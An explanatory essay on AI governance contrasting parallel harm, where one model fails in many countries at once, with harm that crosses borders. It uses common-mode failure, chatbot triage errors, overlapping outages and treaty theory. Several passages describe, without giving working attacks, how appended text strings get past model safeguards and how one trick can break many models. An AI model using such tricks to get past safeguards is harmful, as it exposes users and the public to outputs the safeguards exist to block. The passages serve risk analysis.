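# Harm from one AI model in many countries at once, compared with harm that crosses borders

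## What separates parallel harm from harm that crosses a border?

A company can train an AI model once and then offer it almost everywhere. More than 1 billion people use the chatbot ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, and the answers they get come from a handful of models, all developed by one American company. A fault in such a widely used model can hurt people in dozens of countries on the same day. Governments have more experience with harm that crosses a border, where something done in one country damages its neighbour, and they have sometimes settled these disputes by treaty. It is less clear that they have reason to do so when the harm in each country comes from a product its own people use.

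A well-known case of damage across a border began at a zinc and lead smelter in Trail, British Columbia, Canada. The smelter was about seven miles from the United States, in a river valley that runs south into Washington state. Its sulphur dioxide harmed crops, forest trees and soil on the American side, according to a summary by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). The damage reached farmers there whether or not they had ever bought anything from the smelter. In 1935 the two governments signed a convention, whose text opens the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941). Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for all damage before 1932. A tribunal of three would decide what Canada owed for later damage and whether the smelter had to stop causing it, and both governments promised to carry out the ruling. The convention was a *binding agreement*, meaning a treaty or similar instrument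 that creates legal duties between states.

Now suppose one chatbot gives the same dangerous medical advice in sixty countries. A 36-year-old with asthma is still wheezing after using a rescue inhaler four times. The patient should go to an emergency department at once, but the chatbot recommends seeing a doctor within a day or two. The sixty countries are hypothetical, but a real chatbot gave this advice. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a health feature that OpenAI had launched that January on sixteen versions of this case. They varied the patient's race and sex, the obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends played the symptoms down. The chatbot made the same mistake in fifteen of the sixteen versions.

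In the main test, the chatbot advised too little urgency in 33 of 64 responses about emergencies, but those responses covered only two conditions, asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes. It never did so in a further 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke. Ramaswamy and colleagues also didn't vary the country, so we can only infer that the error would recur abroad. That inference is fairly safe where the model is the same, because the error persisted across the sixteen versions. OpenAI says over 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT for health and wellness advice each week, a figure that an editorial, *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), repeats with some alarm.

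The smelter caused *spillover*, harm that begins with activity in one country and reaches people in another, whether or not the second country uses the product. The chatbot causes *parallel harm*, which occurs in many countries at once, in each through its own use of the same product. Neither is a legal term, and international lawyers define "transboundary harm" separately.

### Providers, states and models

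The *provider* is the company that develops a model and makes it available. The *home state* is the state whose law governs the provider, and a *user state* is any state in which people use the model. For ChatGPT, the provider is OpenAI and the home state is the United States. The home state is normally a user state as well, so its residents face the same risk as people in other user states. In the Trail smelter case, by contrast, the smelter was in Canada and all the damage before the tribunal was in the United States.

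How much a provider can do about a fault depends on where the model runs. ChatGPT is a *hosted model*, one that runs on servers the provider controls, so the provider can change it or switch it off. OpenAI warns in *ChatGPT Supported Countries* that people who use its services outside the supported countries may lose their accounts. The provider of a hosted model can also *geoblock* a function, or switch it off only for users in certain places. It can also carry out a *recall*, which for software means withdrawing, restricting or replacing a product already in use because it is unsafe.

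An *open-weight model* is one whose files anyone can download and run. The provider can publish a repaired version but cannot withdraw existing copies, so the fault remains wherever people keep using the old files.

### Common-mode failure

Engineers worried about single faults that cause many failures long before chatbots existed. Reactor designers install several copies of a critical part so that if one fails, another can do its job. Two breakers that each fail one time in a thousand, independently, will fail together only one time in a million. This calculation is wrong if both breakers contain the same flaw, because their failures are then not independent. *Common-mode/common cause failure*, a review in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, dates the problem to the first use of duplicate parts and attributes it to a "supersafe philosophy" that made designs more complex.

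Wyman and Johnson (1997), in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, describe a failure at Salem, an American nuclear plant. The breakers meant to shut down the reactor had pivots that lacked the lubrication they needed, and their springs were too weak to overcome the friction. Every breaker had the same mechanism, so none would trip when the voltage fell. Wyman and Johnson observe that good quality control does not solve this problem and can make it worse, because it ensures that all the copies share any flaw in the design.

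Identical pieces of hardware usually fail at different times because their wear and surroundings differ. But copies of a program that receive the same inputs will hit the same error together. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, describe the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket, which carried two navigation units with identical hardware and software. When a number grew too large for the active unit, that unit shut down as designed, but the backup had just shut down for the same reason.

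The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, uses "common cause failure" to mean several components failing at the same time because of a single fault. The AI equivalent, a *common-mode failure*, is one fault that makes many separate users or systems fail together because they share the same model.

The engineering term only partly fits the chatbot. The breakers at Salem were supposed to back one another up, so their joint failure removed the protection itself. Chatbot users in Kenya and Norway don't back one another up. If sixty countries get the same bad advice, the total harm is greater than if only one does, but each country is not necessarily worse off because the others got it too.

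A common-mode failure can also be confined to one country's system. Ashmore and colleagues describe a breakdown at NATS, the company that runs British air traffic control. A flight server and its standby ran the same software and shut down one after the other, disrupting up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers. Any traveller stranded abroad by a cancelled flight from Britain suffered spillover, but there was no parallel harm because no other country's controllers were using the server.

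### A test for sorting cases

Harm to people in country B is spillover if it would have happened even if nobody in B used the model. Otherwise, it is parallel harm.

The test compares the harm B suffers with the harm it would suffer if the model were not used there at all, while the fault and the model's use in every other country stayed the same. Use in B includes use that people do not notice, such as a hospital booking system that calls on the model in the background. The harm that would remain is spillover, and the rest is parallel harm, which comes with B's own use. If a fault injures 100 people in B, and 30 of them would have been injured even without any use in B, the spillover is 30 injuries and the parallel harm is 70.

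A foreign chatbot's advice reaches B only because somebody in B asks for it, whereas the farmers in Washington could not have kept the fumes away by declining to use something. B therefore has, at least on paper, a point inside its own territory at which it can step in. The test identifies that difference but does not establish how much this control is worth in practice. One might object that a hosted chatbot's answer comes from servers that may be abroad and from training decisions the provider made in its home state, so that, judged by origin alone, every harmful answer from a foreign model has crossed a border. That is true, and it matters for deciding who is to blame, but B still has a point at which it can step in.

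People tend not to distinguish the two. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Oweke discusses cross-border harms from AI and begins with cancer detection. Algorithms trained on patients in rich countries, he writes, misdiagnose patients across the Global South. This is parallel harm because clinics in the patients' own countries use the product, even though it is foreign. The harm is also unequal, since the errors most affect people whom the training data left out. His other example is European authorities' use of AI to help judge asylum claims, where a wrong result could send someone back to persecution. That is spillover, because the harm could occur without anyone in the country of persecution using the software.

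### Four invented cases

In the medical advice case, patients in A and B ask the same chatbot about the same symptoms, receive wrong advice, and wait too long to get help. If nobody in B used the chatbot, patients there would never receive the advice, so the harm is parallel. This is true whether the provider's home state is A, B or another country.

Next, suppose a hosted model goes down for six hours. Among clinics in B, the outage disrupts only those that dictate their notes to the model. So far, this too is parallel harm. But if a port in A schedules its cranes with the model and the outage delays ships bound for B, B's importers lose money whether or not anyone in B uses the model. An outage that begins as parallel harm can therefore spill over wherever one country depends on services that another country runs on the model.

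In the third case, a criminal group in A uses a model to break into computer networks in B. The attacks would continue even if B banned the model, so the harm is spillover. The provider may be based in a third state. The failure is probably in a *safeguard*, meaning training or a filter that should stop a model from giving harmful output.

The trading model is a harder case. An error makes the model sell a government bond in A, and the price drops by 2 percent on every market where the bond trades. Pension funds in B that hold the bond lose money without having used the model, which is spillover. (Buyers in B gain from the lower price, so the country as a whole loses less than its pension funds do.) If funds in B run the same model, they sell at the same moment and the price drops by 5 percent. By the test, 2 percentage points of the fall are spillover and the other 3 come from B's own use.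 But B's selling also costs the bondholders in A money, so each country's use of the model makes the other's losses worse, which did not happen with the medical advice.

A single fault can easily cause both kinds of harm. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells people with measles that their rash is not contagious and that they may travel. In every country where the chatbot is used, patients go without proper care and infect their families, which is parallel harm. If one patient in country A then flies to a country where nobody uses the chatbot and starts an outbreak there, the same advice has also caused spillover. A failed safeguard can also cause both. If one trick gets past it everywhere, criminals in country B can use the model against people in their own country while criminals in A use it against people in B. The test therefore has to be applied to each harm, one route at a time, because classifying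 a whole fault or model as one kind or the other would quite often be wrong.

Existing work on AI risk does not separate parallel harm from harm that crosses a border. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish four levels at which AI can endanger a whole system. A single widely adopted model can fail, or several models can fail together. A model built into a large online platform can set off feedback loops, and one built into an institution such as the police can create lasting weaknesses. The medical chatbot belongs at the single-model level. Their example at that level is a leading language model whose biased outputs distort hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. That harm spreads across sectors of society, which could happen within one country or across sixty.

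### Two answers about treaties

One view is that parallel harm gives states a shared interest on which they can base a treaty. People in all sixty countries need the same model to stop giving the same bad advice, no government gains from the fault, and one fix to a hosted model would help everyone. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* comes close to this view when it calls for coordinated global action, and Oweke hopes that the United Nations can broker agreements between states. Both infer a need for joint action from the products' worldwide reach, but neither asks whether the harm enters a country through that country's own use.

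The rival view is that parallel harm only increases the number of national responses. Each state where the model is used has its own injured patients, courts and health regulator, and can warn the public, fine the provider or ban the product without anyone else's consent. On this view, a shared goal is a weak basis for a treaty, since most governments want safe bridges but inspect their own.

*Interdependence* means that one state's result depends on what other states choose. Spillover always creates it, as when the harvest in Washington depended on what Canada required of the smelter. Parallel harm can involve it too, though less obviously. B can protect its patients from the chatbot's advice by forbidding the chatbot, whatever A decides, but B may learn of the fault only because A paid for the tests. A provider may also fix a fault for sixty governments that it would not fix for one. Strong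 links like these give states something to bargain over even when no harm crosses a border, but if the links are weak, a treaty would add little to what each government can already do at home.

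## How does one model fail in many countries at once?

ChatGPT users in Lagos and Lima get their answers from the same *weights*, the billions of numbers that the provider sets during training and that determine what the model writes. They also receive the provider's updates, are covered by the same safeguards, and send their questions to the provider's servers. A fault in any of these parts can reach users in both cities, but how quickly it reaches them and who can undo it depend on which part is at fault.

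### Weights, updates and safeguards

A fault in the weights is present from the day the provider releases the model. The asthma advice may have come from such a fault, although the instructions OpenAI wrote for its health feature could also have caused it. A fault in the weights harms people only when somebody asks a question that triggers it, so the harm can build up in many countries for months before anyone connects the cases. Only the provider can retrain a hosted model, and it then has to check that the repair hasn't made something else worse. In the meantime, it can bring back an older model or stop the current one from answering on the topic, both of which are much quicker. Anyone with the skill and computing power can repair their own copy of an open-weight model.

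A fault can also pass from one model to another through *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a second, usually stronger one. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model this way to train versions of Qwen and Llama, two families of models from other companies. If those versions picked up a flaw from R1, withdrawing R1 would not remove the flaw from them.

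An update can introduce a new fault. Suppose a provider tries to make its chatbot more agreeable, and the new version starts to agree with patients who say they don't need a doctor. Users don't have to install anything, so people in every country may be using the new version within hours. Once the provider knows about the fault, it can usually restore the old version just as fast. It can also limit the damage by giving the update to a small share of users first, though this works only if the fault appears early. Updates and repairs to an open-weight model spread more slowly because each operator has to download them.

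A safeguard usually fails because someone finds an input that its designers did not expect, such as a string of odd characters that makes the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The weakness exists everywhere from the start, but it does little harm until someone publishes the trick and anyone can paste it into the same model. The provider of a hosted model can often block a known trick on its own servers, though a slight variation may still work. A hospital or a government in a user state can also put its own filter around a foreign hosted model, so safeguards are the one part that user states can partly repair themselves. People who run an open-weight model can remove its safeguards entirely.

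### Servers, and the outages of 3 September 2026

When servers fail, the model usually stops working immediately wherever people depend on them. Only the provider, or the company that runs the data centre, can restore the servers. A state where people use the model can do little except have an alternative ready.

A chatbot's alternatives can fail at the same time. On 3 September 2026, three of the best-known chatbots stopped working for many users at overlapping times: ChatGPT, Claude (from the American company Anthropic) and Grok (from SpaceXAI). Claude began returning errors at about 13:23 UTC and Grok at 13:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. ChatGPT followed at 14:43. In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Ticong (2026) compared the companies' incident records and found that all three services had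 problems at once for 93 minutes. The overlap was 34 minutes if one counts only the routing error that OpenAI described, which it fixed at 15:17, and not a later period of errors. Grok had the longest outage, at three hours and 37 minutes.

Nobody had established a common cause by the next day, when Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) set out the companies' explanations. OpenAI blamed the routing error, Anthropic an "infrastructure issue", and SpaceXAI an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud reported no downtime that day, and the network company Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were running normally. A failure at one of the big cloud companies would otherwise have been an obvious explanation.

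Two of the three failures, Claude's and Grok's, are plausibly linked. They happened within minutes of each other, and Anthropic was renting a SpaceX data centre, Colossus 1, for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" but did not name them, and Anthropic did not say whose infrastructure had failed. OpenAI's trouble started more than an hour later, and no company has connected it with the other two.

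It is doubtful whether a fourth chatbot, Google's Gemini, also had an outage that day. Users complained about it, and an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally*, lists it among outages "confirmed by the companies". But CircleID found that Google had not acknowledged a Gemini incident and that the company's service history showed none, which is better evidence than the database entry.

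Coincidence therefore remains a possible explanation. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three services to go down together, but outages of single services have become common. The monitoring company Ookla counted six days of high disruption across four major AI apps in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026). A day counted if a service drew more than ten times its usual number of complaints from American users. The more often each service fails, the more often two or three will fail together by chance. Whether the cause was shared made no practical difference that afternoon to a business that had kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT.

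### Fifty countries and one model

To see what changes when countries share a model, suppose that each of 50 countries has a 2 percent chance per year of a serious failure. If each uses its own model and the models fail independently, an average of one country is hit per year. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year departs from that average, is also about one. The chance that no country has a failure in a given year is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent.

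If all 50 countries use the same model and any failure reaches all of them, the average is still one country per year. But in 98 percent of years no country has a failure, and in the other 2 percent all 50 do. The standard deviation rises to 7.

Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Let N be the number of countries, p the yearly chance of failure in each, and ρ the correlation between any two countries, which is 0 if their failures are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Each country contributes p(1−p) to the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Each country also varies together with the N−1 others, which adds ρp(1−p) for each of them. Summing over all N countries gives

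variance = Np(1−p)[1+(N−1)ρ].

With N = 50, p = 0.02 and a weak correlation of ρ = 0.1, the variance is 0.98 × 5.9, or about 5.8. The standard deviation is 2.4, more than double what it would be with no correlation.

| | Independent models (ρ = 0) | Weakly linked models (ρ = 0.1) | One shared model (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of countries hit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 2.4 | 7 |
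| Chance that none is hit | 36% | depends on how the link arises | 98% |
| Chance that all fifty are hit | practically zero | depends on how the link arises | 2% |

When failures are correlated, adding more countries reduces the yearly variation in the share of countries hit only up to a point. At ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation of that share never falls below 4.4 percentage points, whereas with independent failures it would keep falling as countries were added.

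The 2 percent is an invented figure, and real failures come in degrees. But the calculation shows that the average number of failures is the same whether or not countries share a model, and each country's own risk is 2 percent either way. Sharing changes the timing, which matters only if fifty failures in one year are worse than one failure a year for fifty years. They might be if, for instance, every health ministry needs the same few specialists in the same week.

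### Does it help to use several providers?

Suppose instead that the fifty countries use five models from five providers, with ten countries on each. If the models fail independently, the standard deviation falls from 7 to 3.1, and the chance that all fifty countries fail in the same year drops from 2 percent to about one in 300 million. But the chance of a year without any failure also falls, from 98 to 90 percent, because there are five models that could fail instead of one.

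These figures hold only if the models fail independently, and evidence is growing that models from rival companies behave alike. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios each. A good trader buys when an asset is priced below its true value, so they estimated how strongly each model responded to that gap and removed that effect from the analysis, leaving the model's tendency to buy or sell for other reasons. They then measured how closely these tendencies matched in each of the 21 pairs of models.

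The more capable the two models in a pair were, the more closely they matched, whether Ross and colleagues measured capability by users' votes in a chatbot comparison or by a test of knowledge and reasoning. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging more models could reduce the variance of the result only to about half that of a single model. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying from more providers does not address the main cause of correlated failure.

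That conclusion is a little too strong. The study's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven include only three pairs from the same company. An effect of shared provider would have to be very large to show up in three pairs. Each model also appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence. The study better supports the idea that capable models from different companies resemble one another than the idea that the company doesn't matter.

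Similar behaviour is not always harmful. Ross and colleagues also put AI traders into a simulated market alongside others that bought and sold at random. When the AI traders had accurate information, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value as their share of the market grew. In another set of runs, every AI trader received eight comments each round claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When AI traders made up the whole market in these runs, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Each market used only one model family, so the runs do not directly test whether a mix would have done better. But all three families did badly when given the same false comments, so a mix would probably have done badly too. A false story that reaches every model can therefore also make many users fail together, even if they share no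 software.

Forecasting provides a second comparison. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all now several generations old, to estimate the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions whose answers were already known. On average, the errors of two models had a correlation of 0.77. This figure stayed almost the same when Spiro removed the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. However, the method somewhat exaggerates the similarity, because the errors of both models depend on the same outcomes. Two forecasters who both answered 30 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

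Shared weaknesses in safeguards are easier to interpret, because an attack either works on a model or it doesn't. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues counted how many different attacks it takes to break every model in a group. Each attack added a string of text to a harmful request. Breaking all eight models in one group, which came from five providers, took 5.4 attacks on average. That number fell to 4.1 after they trained all eight on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on answers from Claude Opus 4.6. In a less varied group of six models, it fell from 3.3 to 1.7, mostly after the training on Claude's answers.

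The extra training may have caused part of this drop by making each model weaker, rather than by making the models more alike. But in a separate group of ten small models, resistance to attack fell by 15 percent for the group and only 5 percent for the individual models, which suggests that shared weaknesses also played a part. A country that switches to another provider's model may therefore still have some of the same weaknesses.

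Backups can fail together, as the identical breakers at Salem did. Suppose a hospital uses one model to check another, and each gets 2 percent of cases wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 4 cases out of 10,000. If their errors have a correlation of just 0.1, both will be wrong in about 24. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls the extreme case "monoculture collapse", in which AI agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs.

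### Objections to the worry about monoculture

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if everyone plants the same crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that this comparison has misled people. Raghavan's view carries some weight because he co-wrote the 2021 paper that formally set out the worry.

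Hedden and Raghavan's main example is hiring. Critics fear that if every firm uses the same algorithm, a candidate whom one firm rejects will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs stays the same, so the same number of people end up without one. If two firms each hire one of three candidates and every ranking is equally likely, each candidate has a one in three chance of missing out, whether the firms share a ranking (two of the six possible rankings) or each has its own (12 of the 36 combinations).

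This argument does not apply to the medical chatbot. Jobs are limited, so when one candidate is rejected, another can be hired, but nobody gets better advice because a patient in another country got worse advice. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the result changes if each firm hires everyone above a fixed score. A candidate is then more likely to find work when the firms use different algorithms. Medical advice is closer to this case, because whether one answer is safe does not depend on how many others are.

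Two of their other points carry over. First, a shared algorithm can make a fault easier to find and remove, because the bad outcomes all trace back to a single source. This is an advantage for a hosted model, which one fix can repair everywhere. Second, variety helps because several different algorithms contain more information than one, provided each is about as good. They add that a single system combining many algorithms could have the same benefit, though it is unclear whether anyone could build one in practice.

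Another objection is that a faulty answer does no harm unless someone acts on it. Spiro looked for signs that people had adopted the models' errors, using 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The site's combined human forecasts moved towards both the answers the models would have given and the truth. Once Spiro allowed for the movement towards the truth, the remaining influence of the models was too small to distinguish from zero.

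Spiro estimates that the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an influence of the size it measured, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and they made much smaller errors than any of the models. Someone who is wheezing at midnight is less able to catch a mistake. Spiro's result is a good reason not to equate shared errors with shared harm, but it is weak evidence about ordinary users.

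Using several providers protects against some faults better than others. A bad update from one company does not affect its rivals' models. Neither does a server failure, unless the rivals rent space in the same data centre. Using several providers protects less against errors that come from similar training and against tricks that work on many models.

### Does the same fault do equal damage everywhere?

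When a fault reaches every country at once, the damage in each depends on how much people there use the model and what they use it for. In the simulated market with false comments, the pricing error grew steadily as AI traders took a larger share, although each trader received the same misinformation. Likewise, a country where a tenth of clinics rely on a chatbot should suffer less from its bad advice than one where half do.

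The time of day matters too. The September outages began in the middle of the afternoon in Berlin, when offices were busy, and at about half past ten at night in Tokyo. Preparation also varied, so the outages could have affected two hospitals in the same city very differently. Ticong notes that software tied to one provider switches to another automatically only if someone has set this up in advance, and that a backup may lack the right permissions or data when staff first need it.

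Language can produce larger and more lasting differences. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) is about programs that learn to sort things into two classes, such as filters that decide whether to block a request. It proves that if a small group is missing from the training data, every program trained on that data may fail the same members of that group, even if all the programs are accurate overall. Suppose developers draw training examples at random from a pool of requests, and one in 10,000 of those requests is in Somali. A set of 10,000 examples then has a 37 percent chance of containing no Somali. With 50,000 examples, the chance drops below 1 percent.

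Providers do not choose their data purely at random, and they can add a neglected language on purpose, so the theorem describes a risk and does not measure how weak any real filter is in Somali. A gap of this kind harms countries unequally, because English speakers never notice it, but it may affect several providers equally if they trained on the same data. Somali speakers would then gain little by switching to another company's chatbot. Oweke's cancer-detection example is similar, except that the gap concerns patients' bodies rather than their language.

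How much damage results depends partly on local safeguards. A patient who gets bad advice may be able to phone a nurse in one country but have nobody to call in another. A hospital's own filter may catch a dangerous answer that gets through elsewhere, although a filter built on a model with the same weakness would probably miss it too.

The fifty-country calculation can include these differences. Suppose the shared model develops a serious fault in 4 percent of years, and each country then independently has a 50 percent chance of harm. Each country's yearly risk is still 2 percent, but the correlation between countries falls from 1 to about 0.49, and the standard deviation falls from 7 to about 5. A year with a fault would harm about 25 countries, and almost never all fifty. Countries that share a language or have weak health services would tend to be harmed in the same years, which would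 raise the correlation again.

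## Why might a harm common to all countries need no treaty?

A health minister who can block a faulty chatbot for patients in her own country might reasonably doubt that she would gain much from a treaty with dozens of others. Some of the best-known work on why states cooperate supports that doubt.

### Harmony and cooperation

In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) distinguishes harmony from cooperation. In *harmony*, each government pursues its own interests without regard for the others, and its policies automatically help them reach their goals. In *cooperation*, governments adjust their policies to take account of one another's preferences. If their policies conflict and no government tries to adjust, the result is *discord*.

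Suppose two countries lie on the same river, and the upstream one treats its sewage because dirty water would close its own beaches. The downstream country gets cleaner water without having to ask. Keohane calls this harmony. If the upstream country has no beaches, it may keep dumping sewage until its neighbour offers or threatens something, which could lead to either cooperation or discord. Keohane sees cooperation as always a reaction to actual or potential conflict, and writes that "without the specter of conflict, there is no need to cooperate."

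In parallel harm, every health ministry wants the same fault gone, but one country's policy doesn't affect another's. A ban in Kenya does nothing for patients in Norway. This isn't quite harmony, in which each country's policy helps the others, but Keohane's conclusion about harmony still applies because neither government has anything to adjust.

Keohane also warns that harmony is rare in world politics. Free trade could benefit every country overall, yet governments protect industries that lose from foreign competition, and this almost always imposes costs abroad. Likewise, a government that bans a foreign chatbot takes customers away from the company that makes it, and that company's government may see the ban as protectionism. This conflict would be a reason for a treaty that limits bans rather than one that requires them.

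### Stein's two dilemmas

*Why Nations Cooperate* (Stein 1990) examines when self-interested states have reason to stop deciding alone. Stein calls the resulting arrangements *regimes*, a term that covers both treaties and looser conventions. States need no regime when each gets the result it most wants by acting independently. They also will not form one when only one of two states is unhappy, because the other has no reason to bargain. But two kinds of situation give every state involved a reason to decide jointly.

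In a *dilemma of common interests*, states deciding separately produce a result when all of them would prefer a different one. With overfishing, for example, each country does better by catching more fish, whatever the others do, but all would prefer everyone to catch less. Because each remains tempted to cheat, an agreement has to define cheating and give its members a way to detect it. Stein cites arms control agreements, which have elaborate rules on verification.

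In a *dilemma of common aversions*, states want to avoid the same result and can be sure of avoiding it only by coordinating their choices. For example, a pilot and an air traffic controller who share no language could cause a crash, so international aviation rules require control centres to have enough English speakers on duty for pilots who don't speak the local language. Such a rule is mostly followed without enforcement, since anyone who departs from it suffers too.

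Stein's dilemmas of common interests and common aversions arise from the way states' choices combine. He says that if each state's choices affected only its own results, there would be no basis for regimes. The names can mislead, because sixty governments can have a common interest in safe medical advice and a common aversion to injured patients, in the everyday sense, without facing either dilemma.

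Other scholars shared this view. In *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, Krasner (1982) attributes to Stein, Keohane and Robert Jervis the idea that regimes can matter when states acting individually fail to reach a *Pareto-optimal* outcome, one where no state could do better without another doing worse.

### An example with two states

Suppose states A and B each have a factory whose smoke drifts over both countries. A filter costs $6 million and prevents $4 million of damage in each state. If only A installs one, A loses $2 million, while B gains $4 million without paying anything. If both install filters, the two filters together save each state $8 million, so each gains $2 million after paying for its own.

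Yet A always gets 2 more by not installing a filter. It gets 4 instead of 2 if B has a filter, and 0 instead of −2 if B doesn't. B is in the same position, so without an agreement neither installs one. This is a dilemma of common interests, and a promise by both to install filters would leave each state 2 better off. The promise has to be binding because each would gain by breaking it.

Now suppose A and B have no such factories but use the same faulty chatbot. A state that blocks it loses 6, mostly because people can no longer use an otherwise useful service, and prevents 8 of harm, all of it at home. Each state gains 2 by blocking it, whatever the other does, so both block it, and a treaty would only require what they already do.

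If blocking the chatbot prevents only 4 of harm in each country, each country would lose 2 by blocking it, so neither does. People in both countries still suffer the same harm, but a treaty that forced both to block the chatbot would leave each country 2 worse off.

| | Spillover | Parallel harm, blocking saves 8 | Parallel harm, blocking saves 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither acts | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
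| Only A acts | A loses 2, B gains 4 | A gains 2, B gets 0 | A loses 2, B gets 0 |
| Both act | each gains 2 | each gains 2 | each loses 2 |
| Result without a treaty | neither acts | both act | neither acts |
| Effect of a treaty that makes both act | each gains 2 | none | each loses 2 |

The filter and the more useful of the two blocks each cost 6 and prevent 8 of harm in total. They differ only in where the benefit falls. To put this generally, let c be the cost of acting, h the harm a state prevents at home, and s the harm it prevents abroad. A state acts alone if h is greater than c. When all states are alike, a treaty that makes them act improves on their separate choices only if

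h < c < h + s.

The filter meets the condition because 6 lies between 4 and 8. With parallel harm, s is zero, so no value of c can meet the condition, however many countries have the same problem.

Countries may also differ in how much they gain from blocking. Suppose blocking saves 8 in A, where half the clinics rely on the chatbot, and 4 in B, where patients can easily phone a nurse. A blocks the chatbot, B doesn't, and neither has any reason to object to the other's choice. A treaty requiring both to block it would leave B worse off by 2 and A no better off.

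When harm spills over from B into A, A might pay B to reduce it. If smoke crossed the border only from B to A, as the fumes from Trail did, a filter would cost B a net 2 and save A 4. A could pay B 3, leaving both 1 better off. But A has no such reason to pay B to block a chatbot.

A treaty is therefore worthwhile for countries that suffer the same harm only if each country's actions affect the others, and if the gain from the treaty exceeds the cost of reaching and running it. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) likewise starts from the premise that international cooperation is complex and costly and that not every AI issue requires it.

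Gomez and Machado (2026) make a similar distinction for AI incidents, but only for the less severe ones. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, they propose eight criteria for deciding whether to escalate an incident. If the harm falls below their severity threshold, they ask whether containing it requires coordination across borders. Harm above the threshold can trigger escalation without that question. This may be sensible for an international alert, which takes little effort to send and involves little commitment. It would be a poor rule for deciding when to write a treaty, because in the example even a very large parallel harm gives each state enough reason to act alone.

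### What the example assumes

The case against a treaty assumes that each state can shut the model out, knows about the fault, can deal with the provider on equal terms, and is not harmed by what other states choose to do. Some models are easier to shut out than others.

A state has less reason to block the model if it cannot shut it out completely. A block that costs 6 and would prevent 8 of harm if it worked perfectly prevents only 4 if half the users get around it, so it is no longer worth imposing. A government that has never heard of the fault will not impose a block either, because it counts the benefit as zero. In both cases people go unprotected, but a treaty is useful only if another state could help, for example by sharing what it knows.

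The assumption about the provider matters because a government's rules do not determine how a company will behave. *AI regulation* (Lancieri 2025) describes a simple model in which a government regulates conduct that harms its own citizens and has no influence over other countries' rules. Companies then either adapt their products or try to evade the rules by exploiting differences between countries. If they evade the rules, the government must either tolerate the evasion or extend its rules across borders. One possible outcome is no regulation. The two-state example leaves all of this out because it assumes that a state can block the chatbot and get the full benefit.

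The argument against a treaty assumes that other states' choices do no harm, and this has to hold almost exactly. In the earlier case, blocking the chatbot costs a country 6 and prevents 4 of harm at home. If sixty countries use the chatbot, each block might also prevent 0.05 of harm in each of the other 59. When all sixty block it, each country then avoids 4 of harm through its own block and 2.95 through the others', for a net gain of 0.95. No country would block the chatbot alone, so there is a case for a treaty, provided the treaty itself costs each country less than 0.95. An effect too small to notice between any two countries can therefore matter among sixty. This is the weakest point in the argument against a treaty, because many countries share the most widely used models.

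### Treaties about what governments do at home

The example also treats states as purely self-interested, and some real treaties, most obviously those on human rights, are hard to explain that way. A government that tortures prisoners usually injures people in its own country, and stopping does not help prisoners in neighbouring countries. Yet there are seven major United Nations human rights treaties, and Posner (2008), in *Human Welfare, Not Human Rights*, reported that between 70 and nearly 100 percent of UN members had joined each of them.

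These agreements can constrain governments. Moravcsik (2000), in *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes*, examines the European Convention on Human Rights, which took effect in 1953. The convention allows individuals to bring complaints against their own governments, and its court can issue binding rulings. When the court ruled against Britain's exclusion of gay people from the armed forces, the government immediately announced that it would comply. Governments can also challenge one another under most human rights treaties, but they almost never do, as one would expect if a violation in one country does little harm to the others.

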